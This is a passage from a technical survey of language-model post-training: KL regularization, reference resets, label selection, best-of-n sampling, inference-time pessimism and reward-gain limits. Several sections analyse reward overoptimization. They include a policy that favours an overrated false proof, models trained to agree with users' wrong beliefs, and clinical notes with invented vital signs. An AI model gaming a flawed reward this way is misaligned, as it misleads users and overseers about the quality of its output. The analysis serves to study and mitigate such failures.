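In the more labor-intensive version, annotators compare the new samples so that the data cover π̂. At β = 0.25, 72 percent of the pairs that the KL-regularized policy generates contain D, compared with 2 percent of pairs from the reference policy. This version requires repeated annotation and training as the policy changes, and annotators have to recognize the false proof.

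### Reference resets

Some training recipes periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a reason for this that is unrelated to reward error. They assume an exact reward and study how much probability a policy gives to the set of optimal responses during training.

The probability of a best response can fall even while expected reward rises. The same feedback that lets a common correct answer crowd out a rarer one also lets a common second-best response gain probability faster than a rare best one, making the best one less likely. Huang, Jiang and colleagues construct a problem in which the base model gives a best response at least one time in six, yet REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, drives that probability close to zero. REINFORCE then needs a number of steps exponential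 in 1/√ε to get within ε of the best reward. This happens even with exact gradients, and no KL penalty toward the base model fixes it, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy is too weak to prevent the collapse.

Resets allow a strong penalty in each round without tying the final policy to the base model. If every round reached its optimum, the policy after t rounds would be

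π_t(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(t r(y)/β),

and its regret would be at most (β/t) log C, where C is the average over prompts of one over the base model's probability of a best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove nearly the same rate for approximate updates, and show that on most prompts every intermediate policy keeps at least half of the base model's probability on the optimal set. In the prime-number example with accurate rewards and β = 1, their bound asks for 121 rounds to bring regret below 0.01, each within a KL divergence of about 10⁻⁷ of its target. Exact updates would need five.

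The formula for π_t implies that after t exact rounds at strength β, the policy is the ordinary KL-regularized optimum at strength β/t. Resets thus solve an optimization problem by steadily removing the protection that a fixed reference provided. They are safe only if the reward is accurate or new labels correct it between rounds. With the example's faulty reward model and β = 1, true reward falls from 0.83 after two rounds to 0.003 after ten. Exact resets also leave B at one fifth of A's probability in every round.

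### Choosing which responses to label

If labels are expensive, it matters which responses get them. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who has a cheap judge, can afford a few expert labels, and uses them to correct the judge before training. Let ρ be the distribution from which the developer draws responses to label. For a corrected reward r̂, they prove that

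KL-regularized regret ≤ (K/(2β)) Var_ρ(r̂ − r*),

where K is the largest value of π(y)/ρ(y) over all responses and over the KL-regularized optima for rewards between r̂ and r*. Labels from the reference policy make K large if training might move to a response that the reference rarely gives.

The true reward is unknown, so Dandapanthula and colleagues assume that it and the corrected reward both lie in a set around the judge's reward. The best ρ in the worst case is the *envelope*, which gives each response a probability proportional to the highest probability that it has under any optimum for a reward in the set. Let π_j be the policy trained on the uncorrected judge. If the correction has a variance of at most M² under π_j and a range of at most S, the envelope is proportional to

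π_j(y) / [π_j(y) + (1 − π_j(y)) exp(−s(y)/β)],

with s(y) the smaller of S and M/√(π_j(y)(1 − π_j(y))). Developers can sample from it by drawing responses from π_j and keeping each with a suitable probability.

In the four-response example at β = 0.25, setting M = 1 and S = 2 makes the set just large enough to contain the true reward. The envelope then gives A, B and D about 25 percent each and C 24 percent. Twenty labels from the envelope have a 0.3 percent chance of missing D, compared with 82 percent for twenty labels from the reference policy. B also gets more labels than under either π_ref or π_j, so here the method gathers evidence about a rare good response instead of penalizing it.

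When responses are long, each may have a probability far below exp(−S/β). The formula then multiplies all of them by nearly the same factor, so the envelope is almost identical to π_j. Dandapanthula and colleagues find, however, that the reweighting is necessary when a judge overrates several bad outputs to different degrees. They acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify the assumption that the true reward lies in the set.

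In one of their tests, a user stated a wrong belief about each of 58 trivia questions, and a judge rewarded the model for agreeing. Optimizing against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1 to 37.7 percent. With 256 labels drawn from the original model, the error rate stayed above 33 percent, while with 256 drawn from the envelope it fell to 2.1 percent. The setting was unusually favourable because each question had only two possible answers and a label corrected the judge's score exactly.

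The other test was closer to practice. Qwen3-4B wrote clinical notes from transcripts, and the judge rewarded complete documentation, which encouraged invented vital signs. A stronger model rewrote the judge's instructions after seeing eight labelled notes:

| Model | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained, labels from the original model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
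| Trained, labels from the envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the decline, but quality barely rose above its starting value. Physicians could not review thousands of notes, so the reference scores came from GPT-5.6 Terra. The experiment therefore measures agreement with a stronger model, which may make its own errors.

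## Best-of-n sampling with ties and an inaccurate reward model

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score. Its only setting, n, controls both how likely a good response is to appear among the samples and how far the output drifts from the reference policy.

### The divergence formula

For years, papers gave the KL divergence between the output of best-of-n and the reference policy as

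log n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.64 at n = 4 and 3.6 at n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. Their proof lines up the responses between 0 and 1, from lowest reward to highest, and gives each an interval as long as its reference probability. Sampling from the reference policy then means picking a uniformly random point and returning the response whose interval contains it. Best-of-n picks n points and keeps the rightmost, which has density nuⁿ⁻¹ at position u. A response whose interval runs from a to b therefore has probability bⁿ − aⁿ.

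The formula is the divergence of the rightmost point's distribution from the uniform distribution, ∫ nuⁿ⁻¹ log(nuⁿ⁻¹) du. But the output is a response, which identifies only the interval containing that point. Merging the points of an interval averages the density over it, which can only lower the divergence.

The gap between the formula and the true divergence can be arbitrarily large. In the earlier case of two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, the true divergence is log 2 − h(1/2ⁿ), where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.69, while the formula grows without bound as n increases.

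Beirami and colleagues show that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) Σ π_ref(y)², where the sum is the probability that two independent draws are identical. The formula is therefore accurate when repeats are very unlikely. They also show that if the best response has reference probability p, the gap for large n is at least about log(np), so the formula is inaccurate once n is large enough for the best response to be drawn repeatedly. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same upper bound in a more general setting.

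For a better estimate, Beirami and colleagues treat the best response exactly and everything below it as continuous, which gives

d_n(p) = (1 − p)ⁿ [log n + (n − 1) log(1 − p) − (n − 1)/n] + [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ] log([1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]/p).

If p is the reference probability of the best response, this is a proven upper bound. Developers rarely know that probability, so the proposed estimator uses the reference probability of whichever response best-of-n returned. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. Beirami and colleagues conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence. They haven't proved this, but it held in tens of thousands of randomly generated cases.

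The estimator stayed close to the exact divergence in numerical tests. For uniform distributions over 10 to 10,000 responses, the exact divergence levelled off when n was about the number of responses. A harder test had five responses, where the best had a probability of 0.0001 and the others were equally likely. The divergence levelled off early, then rose again at n ≈ 10,000, when the best response started to appear. In such cases the estimate can vary a lot between runs, depending on whether the draws include a rare response. With Gemma 9B and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the old formula already overestimated the divergence at n ≈ 20.

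The bound holds for more than best-of-n. Whatever rule selects one of n draws, it returns a response from a set with reference probability p at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the time, since otherwise no draw falls in the set. Best-of-n with continuous rewards reaches this limit for every set of top-scoring responses at once, so no other rule can produce a more concentrated output. It follows that every selection rule has a divergence of at most log n − (n − 1)/n and a coverage coefficient of at most n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. (This extension is a derivation made here.)

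### Win rates

Beirami and colleagues also prove that best-of-n beats a single reference response at most n/(n + 1) of the time, counting ties as half a win. If we draw n + 1 responses and set one aside at random as the opponent, the highest-scoring response is among the other n with probability n/(n + 1), provided all the scores differ. Repeated responses lower the win rate, because best-of-n and the reference model can then produce the same response and tie. As n grows, the gap between the win rate and n/(n + 1) tends to half the reference model's probability of producing the best response.

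### What ties change

All these results assume that no two responses have the same reward. Without that assumption, the formula bⁿ − aⁿ fails for single responses. Under the true rewards in the four-response example, the correct answers A and B tie for the highest reward, and the chance of drawing neither in n samples is 0.4ⁿ. If a is the share of responses that score below a given response and b is the share that score no higher than it, the formula gives A and B a probability of 1 − 0.4ⁿ each, which adds up to nearly 2 for large n.

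The remedy is to give the tied group a single interval and then divide its probability among the members. Wahi defines best-of-n as choosing at random among the draws that tie for the highest score. Each draw that lands in the group follows the reference policy's distribution within the group, so random tie-breaking keeps A five times as likely as B. As n grows, the output approaches the filtered model, as the KL-regularized optimum does when β goes to zero.

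A real reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. With scores of 1.000001 and 1, best-of-n treats one as strictly better:

| Scores of A and B | A, n = 10 | B, n = 10 | Divergence, large n | Measured win rate, large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, random tie-breaking | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0.51 | 70% |
| A slightly higher | 99.9% | 0.09% | 0.69 | 75% |
| B slightly higher | 34.9% | 65.1% | 2.30 | 95% |

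The output is correct more than 99.9 percent of the time in every row, but a score difference in the sixth decimal place changes B's share from less than 0.1 percent to nearly two thirds. The same difference would barely change the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.1, because that optimum depends on the size of a score gap as well as its sign.

The measured win rates are misleading too. If B scores slightly higher, best-of-n beats the reference policy 95 percent of the time according to the reward model, but 70 percent of the time according to a judge who counts A and B as equal. How the judge counts ties matters just as much. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) shows that the no-ties value lies between the win rate that counts ties as wins and the one that doesn't. In the first row, those two rates are 100 and 40 percent.

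With ties, the upper bounds on divergence and win rate still hold, because the proofs also apply to groups of tied responses, but the estimator becomes less accurate. For large n in the first row, it averages 0.96 instead of 0.51, because it uses the probability of A or B alone rather than their combined 0.6. The error can be much larger for language models. In the earlier case of 1,000 equally good phrasings with a combined reference probability of one half, the true divergence at n = 100 is 0.69, while the estimate is about 3.6, no better than the old formula. Using the total probability of the tied group would correct this, but only if we know which responses tie.

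Beirami and colleagues also study rewind-and-repeat, which handles ties more easily. It samples responses until one reaches a fixed score, then returns that one. If a share w of reference responses qualify, the output distribution is the reference policy restricted to those responses, and its divergence from the reference policy is log(1/w). If the method takes M draws, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) is an unbiased estimate of this divergence, with the sum taken as zero when M = 1. With a threshold of 0.5 and the true rewards, the method returns A and B in the same ratio as the reference policy, and small errors in their scores have no effect.

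However, the threshold has to suit the prompt. With the example's faulty reward model, rewind-and-repeat returns D, the false proof, 1.6 percent of the time if the threshold is 0.5. If the threshold is 1.5, it always returns D, after an average of 100 draws. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n gives a higher win rate for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given number of draws.

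### Overoptimization in the example

The faulty reward model ranks D first, A and B next, and C last. Best-of-n returns D whenever D is among the draws, and it returns C ("27") only if every draw is C. The expected true reward is therefore

0.99ⁿ − 0.39ⁿ.

| n | Probability of D | Learned reward | True reward | Win rate by learned reward | Win rate by true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.62 | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
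| 5 | 4.9% | 1.04 | 0.94 | 70% | 67% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.18 | 0.82 | 75% | 61% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 1.39 | 0.61 | 81% | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.63 | 0.37 | 88% | 38% |

True reward peaks at n = 5, and from n = 51 onward the policy does worse than a single draw from the reference. A win rate computed with the reward model is poor evidence of improvement. At n = 100, the win rate of best-of-n is 88 percent under the reward model but 38 percent under the true rewards.

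Best-of-5 still does better than the KL-regularized optimum, whose true reward never exceeds 0.83. At about the same learned reward, best-of-5 returns D 4.9 percent of the time, compared with 10.2 percent for the KL-regularized optimum at β = 0.5 and 3.2 percent for the χ²-regularized one at β = 0.62. Best-of-5 does better than KL because the number of draws is limited, and best-of-n can multiply a response's probability by at most n. Best-of-5 is also unaffected by how much the reward model overrates D, so its true reward would be the same if D's score were 10 instead of 2.

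When rewards are continuous, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at reward percentile u by nuⁿ⁻¹, according to the density in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). The KL-regularized optimum instead multiplies it by a constant times exp(r(y)/β). The two policies coincide only if r(y) equals β(n − 1) log u plus a constant, so how closely they agree depends on how the rewards are distributed.

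### How regret depends on n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues bound the true reward that best-of-n loses when its reward model is inaccurate. Let rewards lie between 0 and R_max, and let π be any comparison policy. If n is at least a constant times C(π) log(R_max/ε), then, up to a constant factor,

regret ≤ R_max C(π) log(R_max/ε)/n + √(nε²).

The first term covers the risk that n draws contain nothing as good as a response from π. To bound it, we can imagine using the draws to imitate π by rejection sampling, which accepts each draw with probability proportional to π(y)/π_ref(y), capped at 1. If the cap applies only above a ratio of M, it affects responses with total probability at most C(π)/M under π. If n is a little larger than M, the draws almost always include one that the procedure accepts. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring draw, so its learned reward is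 at least as high as that of the accepted draw.

The second term is the loss from overestimation. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument used for other policies bounds overestimation by √(C(π̂)ε²), and the coverage coefficient of best-of-n is at most n.

More draws shrink the first term and enlarge the second. The two balance at n of order (R_max C(π) log(R_max/ε)/ε)^(2/3), where the bound becomes

(R_max C(π) ε² log(R_max/ε))^(1/3).

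With good coverage, regret is then of order ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for all methods is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, these are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Huang and colleagues prove that neither part of this result can be much improved. For any n above a constant, there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n loses at least about √(nε²). For example, suppose common responses have a true and learned reward of ε√n, while a rare response with reference probability 1/n has a true reward of zero but a learned reward slightly above ε√n. The mean squared error is about (1/n) × ε²n = ε². Best-of-n selects the rare response at least 63 percent of the time, so it loses at least 0.63ε√n on average.

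They also show that for every n there is a problem with good coverage on which best-of-n loses at least about ε^(2/3). Therefore, no choice of n based only on ε and C(π) is safe. But the problem can depend on n, so a developer who can test outputs against the true reward might still find a good n for a particular task.

These worst cases require large errors on rare responses. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation ε, the largest of n errors would average at most ε√(2 log n). At n = 10,000, that is 4.3ε, compared with 100ε for √(nε²). *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same bound to true rewards: if they are normally distributed, no selection rule can gain more than √(2 log n) standard deviations on average, even with a perfect reward model. Raising n from 100 to 10,000 increases that limit only from 3.0 to 4.3, so a small gain may come with a much larger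 risk.

### Why ties make best-of-n look better

Best-of-n has a stronger guarantee if no response is much more likely under the comparison policy than under the reference. Let C_∞ be the largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y). If n is at least C_∞, regret is at most a constant times

R_max exp(−n/C_∞) + √(nε²).

The chance of missing a good response now falls exponentially in n, so a much smaller n is enough. With n near C_∞ log(R_max/ε), regret is of order √(C_∞ε²), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the lower bound's dependence on ε, but C_∞ can be exponentially larger than C(π).

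Ties remove that difference when the comparison policy chooses among the equally good responses in proportion to their reference probabilities. The ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is then the same for all of them, so C_∞ equals C(π), which is 1.67 in the example. Ignoring constants, the guarantee suggests about four draws, close to the actual optimum of five.

Huang and colleagues make this point about mathematics problems, where an answer is either right or wrong, but they describe the comparison policy as uniform over correct answers. The coefficients C and C_∞ are equal only if the policy gives A and B in the same ratio as the reference does. If the policy gave A and B equally often, C would be 3 and C_∞ would be 5.

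### Pessimism at inference time

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the number of draws from the strength of regularization. It samples approximately from the χ²-regularized optimum, which χPO approaches through training. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ for which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) over these draws is 1.
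3. Draw n new responses. Accept each in turn with probability max(0, r̂(y) − λ)/(R_max − λ), and return the first one accepted.
4. If none qualifies, return one more draw from the reference policy.

In the four-response example with β = 0.62 and R_max = 2, the threshold is zero. The procedure always accepts D, accepts A and B half the time each, and never accepts C. It needs 3.2 draws on average and achieves a true reward of 0.97, the same as the χ²-regularized optimum. Allowing 1,000 draws barely changes these figures, because the procedure stops at the first acceptance. Best-of-1,000 would return D almost every time.

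The guarantee requires n to be at least a constant times R_max/β, up to a logarithmic factor. Regret then satisfies the earlier bound for the χ² penalty up to a constant factor, so the right β again gives the best possible order, √(C(π)ε²). Reaching that rate takes about R_max√C(π)/ε draws. Huang and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because with fewer than about 1/ε draws, every method has regret of at least about 1/n on some problem. Rejection sampling from the KL-regularized optimum can require exp(R_max/β) draws. At β = 0.1 and R_max = 1, that is about 22,000 draws, compared with a small multiple of 10 for the χ² version.

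Huang and colleagues call their method "scaling-monotonic" and prove that, for a fixed β, its regret bound holds at every sufficiently large n. True reward can still fall as n grows, because the method may beat the bound at a small n and then lose that advantage. As with χPO, developers usually can't calculate the best β, and if β is too small, the method still selects overrated responses.

### Tests on mathematics and science questions

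Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on GSM8K (grade-school word problems), harder problems from the MATH dataset, and college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. They generated about 20,000 responses to each prompt and resampled from these. The table shows the relative change in accuracy, compared with a single response from Mistral-7B, when up to 8,192 draws were available:

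| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −12.1% | +4.2% | −20.1% | +10.3% |
| Gemma-RM | +22.5% | +25.4% | +47.5% | +46.2% |
| Llama-RM | +58.3% | +57.3% | +133.1% | +129.6% |
| Armo-RM | +63.7% | +53.2% | +102.1% | +91.4% |

Standard errors are about 2 points for GSM8K and 7 to 12 for MATH. Pessimism clearly helps with OASST, the smallest reward model. With Armo-RM on GSM8K, it loses about ten points, because the reward model is good enough that discounting its high scores hurts more than it helps. On a GSM8K prompt that Huang and colleagues examined, Armo-RM gave its highest score to a correct response, so best-of-n would always find a right answer with enough draws.

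The comparison gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report the best β for their method but fix n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They acknowledge that the two methods perform similarly if n is also well chosen. All three tasks have right-or-wrong answers, so correct responses tie, and theory predicts that best-of-n does well in that case. A small test on open-ended instructions was too noisy to show which method was better. The experiments therefore support pessimism mainly as protection against a poor reward model or a badly chosen n.

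### Softer selection

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) keeps best-of-n's draws but picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̂(y)/λ), where λ is now a temperature. As λ goes to zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-n. For a fixed λ, the output distribution approaches the KL-regularized optimum with β = λ as n grows. The paper proves that the KL divergence between the two shrinks like 1/n, and in general no faster.

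Softening solves the problem with near ties, because a score difference of 0.000001 has almost no effect on which response the method picks. It only partly solves overoptimization, because with many draws a low temperature has the same effect as a weak KL penalty. In the example, best-of-5 achieves more true reward than soft selection with unlimited draws at any temperature.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found a similar trade-off when it applied soft selection to 75 candidate actions from robot-control models. Without selection, the policy completed 43.8 percent of tasks safely. Some settings raised that rate by 8 to 9 percentage points, but very soft selection lost most of the gain. No single temperature was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls soft selection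 "a modest mitigation".

### Selection with privacy

Random selection can also protect the privacy of the people whose judgements trained the reward model. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) propose PrivBoN, which adds Gumbel noise of scale σ to each score and returns the response with the highest noisy score. PrivBoN has the same output distribution as soft best-of-n with λ = σ. If one person's data can change any score by at most Δ, PrivBoN with σ = 2Δ/ε_p satisfies differential privacy with budget ε_p.

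Their regret theorem assumes that reward errors are normally distributed under the reference policy. For a large enough n, regret is at most of order

σC(π) + ε²/σ + √(C(π)ε²),

plus a sampling term that shrinks with n. The best noise level is σ = ε/√C(π), which gives a bound of 3√(C(π)ε²) in the limit. If privacy requires less noise than this, Jain and colleagues describe privacy as free. With ε = 0.35, Δ = 0.1 and C(π) = 2, that is true for any budget above about 0.8. But developers must then add the larger amount of noise that alignment calls for. If they add only what privacy requires, the second term grows as the privacy budget does.

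The bound can fail without the assumption about errors. In the four-response example, the recommended σ is 0.155, and with unlimited draws PrivBoN then returns D 91 percent of the time. Its true reward is 0.91 lower than the filtered model's, a larger gap than the 0.77 that the bound would allow if it applied. The χ²-regularized optimum at the same strength returns D only 8 percent of the time.

A second method, PrivITP, adds Gaussian noise to both the threshold and the scores in InferenceTimePessimism. Its theorem requires only a bound on mean squared error, and it bounds regret by a sampling term plus a term of order √(C(π)(ε² + R_max σ)), where σ is the total noise. Noise can outweigh reward-model error in this bound even when σ is small. In the example, the two contribute equally at σ = 0.02.

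Jain and colleagues tested PrivBoN and PrivITP on Phi-3-Mini with 4,096 draws. With the OASST reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.2 percent, while PrivBoN raised it by 0.3 percent and PrivITP by 0.8 percent. With Armo-RM on MMLU, best-of-n raised accuracy by 8.4 percent, PrivBoN by 3.4 percent and PrivITP by 5.6 percent.

Jain and colleagues report that best-of-n with Llama-RM lowered Phi-3-Mini's accuracy on MMLU by 12.7 percent, whereas Huang and colleagues, whose setup they follow, found a gain of 25.4 percent with twice as many draws. The standard errors are 2.9 and 6.1 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Some other detail of the setup must matter a great deal, so it is risky to choose a selection method from published averages alone.

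The privacy loss of PrivITP depends on how many candidates it rejects before accepting one, so a service can answer more questions if it usually accepts one early. In a test with 16 candidates per question, counting the actual rejections allowed about three times as many answers as assuming the worst case each time. However, the total differential privacy budget was 50, which gives almost no formal protection because one person's data could change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

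## How much reward alignment can gain, computed from reference samples

A policy can gain reward only by moving away from the reference policy, and how far it moves limits how much it can gain. For the KL-regularized optimum, a developer can calculate the gain before any training, using scored samples from the reference policy.

### The square-root bound

Let μ be the average reward under π_ref. The reward is *sub-Gaussian* with variance factor σ² if its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance σ², in the sense that

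log E_{π_ref}[exp(s(r − μ))] ≤ s²σ²/2 for every s.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* proves that every policy π then satisfies

E_π[r] − E_{π_ref}[r] ≤ √(2σ² KL(π‖π_ref)).

The proof uses the fact that no policy can score above β log Z on the KL-regularized objective. After subtracting μ from every reward, this means that for any β > 0,

gain ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + β log E_{π_ref}[exp((r − μ)/β)] ≤ β KL(π‖π_ref) + σ²/(2β).

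Here β is a number we can choose freely rather than a training setting. Choosing β = σ/√(2 KL) minimizes the right-hand side and gives the square root.

A reward with range L is always sub-Gaussian with σ² = L²/4, so σ² = 1 works for the learned reward in the four-response example. A direct calculation shows that σ² = 0.26 is enough:

| β | KL divergence | Gain in learned reward | Bound, σ² = 0.26 | Bound, σ² = 1 |
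|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.86 |
| 0.1 | 4.58 | 1.38 | 1.54 | 3.02 |

With the smaller σ², the bound is within about 12 percent of the actual gain, but finding this σ² requires knowing how often the reference policy produces D, the false proof.

Rewards with heavier tails allow larger gains. If the reward is *sub-gamma*, meaning that the log-average above is at most s²σ²/(2(1 − cs)) for 0 < s < 1/c, the limit becomes √(2σ² KL) + c KL. No algorithm can beat these limits, but a reference policy that more often produces exceptionally good responses can raise them. Heavy-tailed rewards have no finite limit of this kind, which is why KL control can fail for them.

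Knowing the tails under the aligned policy can tighten the bound. If the reward is also sub-Gaussian under π, with variance factor σ_π², then for any α between 0 and 1,

gain ≤ √(2((1 − α)σ_π² + ασ²) D_α(π‖π_ref)/α),

where D_α(π‖π_ref) = log(Σ_y π(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α))/(α − 1) is the Rényi divergence. As α approaches 0, this becomes √(2σ_π² KL(π_ref‖π)), with the KL divergence reversed. In the example at β = 0.1, the reversed version lowers the limit only from 1.54 to 1.50.

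### From learned to true reward

A limit on the gain in learned reward says little about true reward unless the two are close. If the largest error is h, the two gains differ by at most 2h times the total variation distance between the policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* bounds that distance by

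n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)),

or 0.53 at n = 5 and 0.95 at n = 100. With errors of at most 0.1, best-of-5 therefore keeps all but 0.11 of its learned gain. In the example, h is 2 and the allowance is 2.14, more than the whole range of the true reward.

For the KL-regularized optimum π̂, the paper proves that

gain in r* ≤ gain in r̂ − β log E_{π_β}[exp((e − ē)/β)],

where e = r̂ − r*, ē is its average under π_ref, and π_β is the optimum for the true reward. The subtracted term is large if the reward model badly overrates responses that π_β still produces. At β = 0.25 in the example, it lowers the limit from 0.85 to 0.71. The actual gain in true reward is −0.08. The paper presents this result as an explanation of why true reward falls under heavy optimization, but an upper limit of 0.71 doesn't imply any fall.

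### An exact formula for the gain

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, make three criticisms of the square-root bound: it gives only an upper limit, it depends on an aligned policy that nobody has yet, and it assumes sub-Gaussian rewards. They replace it with an equation for the KL-regularized optimum, which follows from the identity behind DPO, r(y) = β log[π_β(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z. Averaging under π_β gives β KL(π_β‖π_ref) + β log Z, and averaging under π_ref gives −β KL(π_ref‖π_β) + β log Z. Subtracting one from the other leaves

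gain = β[KL(π_β‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π_β)].

The sum in brackets is the *Jeffreys divergence*. In the example at β = 0.5, training on the learned reward gives divergences of 0.38 and 0.44, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41.

The equation is exact and needs no assumption about tails, but it doesn't disprove square-root scaling, contrary to what Monteiro Paes and colleagues say. If rewards under π_ref are normally distributed with variance σ², the optimum raises the mean reward by σ²/β at a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²), so the gain is exactly √(2σ² KL). Their other objections are also fairly weak, because bounded rewards are always sub-Gaussian and their own method estimates the KL divergence without an aligned policy.

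### Measuring with a different reward

The same paper's most useful result covers a policy trained on one reward, r, and judged by another, r′. Let w(y) = exp(r(y)/β)/E_{π_ref}[exp(r/β)], which is the ratio π_β(y)/π_ref(y) for the policy trained on r. Then E_{π_β}[r′] = E_{π_ref}[w r′], and since w averages 1 under π_ref,

gain in r′ = E_{π_ref}[w r′] − E_{π_ref}[w] E_{π_ref}[r′] = Cov(r′, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)],

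with the covariance and the last average both taken under the reference policy. This is ordinary reweighting of samples, and *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) calls the covariance identity standard.

In the example, r = r̂ and r′ = r*. At β = 0.5, exp(r̂/β) is 7.39 for A and B, 1 for C and 54.6 for D, with an average of 5.37. Expected true reward is 0.6 × 7.39/5.37 = 0.83, a gain of 0.23, while learned reward rises by 0.41. At β = 0.25, exp(r̂/β) is 2,981 for D and the average is 63. Learned reward now rises by 0.85, but true reward falls by 0.08.

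Ties cause no difficulty, because the identity doesn't refer to a best response. A and B enter these sums only through their combined probability of 0.6. The measure r′ doesn't have to be a reward. If r′ is 1 for B and 0 for everything else, the identity predicts how often the aligned policy will answer "29", which is 13.8 percent at β = 0.5. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (Jin, Hamdaqa and Precup, 2026) uses a measure that favours rare correct answers, so that a small update's gain tracks how many distinct correct answers K attempts will find.

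They also show how the square-root law changes when r′ differs from r. For a small KL divergence,

gain in r′ ≈ √(2 KL) × Cov(r′, r)/sd(r),

where sd(r) is the standard deviation of r under π_ref. If r′ is the true reward, this is √(2 Var(r*) KL) times the correlation between the true and learned rewards. That correlation is 0.92 in the example, which would make the reward model look excellent, but it only predicts the start of training.

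As 1/β increases, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of r* and r̂ under the current policy, so it falls once that covariance is negative. In the example, the covariance is the probability of a correct answer times (1 − average learned reward). Expected true reward therefore peaks when the average learned reward reaches 1, near β = 0.55.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) claim in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that true reward has at most one turning point as optimization gets stronger, for best-of-n and a class of similar methods. The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. Suppose we add a correct response E to the example, with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸ and a learned reward of 3. The KL-regularized optimum's true reward is then 0.83 at β = 0.5, 0.02 at β = 0.1 and nearly 1 at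 β = 0.05. Best-of-n likewise almost always returns D with 500 draws and E with a billion.

A single turning point follows if average true reward changes direction at most once as the learned score rises. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune algorithm finds that point from paired learned and true scores.

### How close existing methods come

Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the limit for two tasks. In one, Zephyr-7B answered BeaverTails prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful responses. In the other, Pythia-1B summarized Reddit posts. They drew 10,000 responses per prompt and varied β from 0.01 to 10. For comparison, they ran best-of-n with up to 10,000 draws and trained policies with GRPO and with PPO, another common reinforcement-learning algorithm, using 13 to 15 settings for each algorithm on each task. These are the largest gains in learned reward within the range of KL divergence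 that the estimates covered:

| Task | Estimated limit | Best-of-n | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses | 2.764 | 2.722 | 2.117 | 2.084 |
| Summaries | 0.387 | 0.385 | 0.282 | 0.214 |

They conclude that best-of-n is almost optimal and that GRPO and PPO leave much of the possible gain unused. The first two columns are nearly equal, but this is weak evidence that best-of-n is almost optimal. As β approaches zero, the estimated limit becomes the highest score in the sample minus the average score. With 10,000 samples, that difference is an estimate of best-of-10,000's gain, so the two numbers would nearly agree even if the real limit were much higher.

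The agreement at smaller divergences is more informative. Khalaf and colleagues provide separate support with a variant that draws 1 plus a Poisson-distributed number of responses. When learned rewards are uniformly distributed, the variant's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the optimum with the same learned reward.

The shortfall of GRPO and PPO is too large to dismiss in the same way. But all these gains are in learned reward, and the experiments don't show which method gained the most true reward.

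### The cost of using the wrong reward

Applying the covariance identity once with r* and once with r̂ gives the true reward lost by training on the learned reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues bound the size of this difference by

(W/β) × sd(r*) × ε,

where ε² is the reward-model error and W is at most one divided by the smallest reference probability. In the example at β = 0.5, the loss is 0.09 and the bound is 19.6. With real responses, whose probabilities can be below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰, the bound is hopelessly loose unless β is large compared with the range of the rewards.

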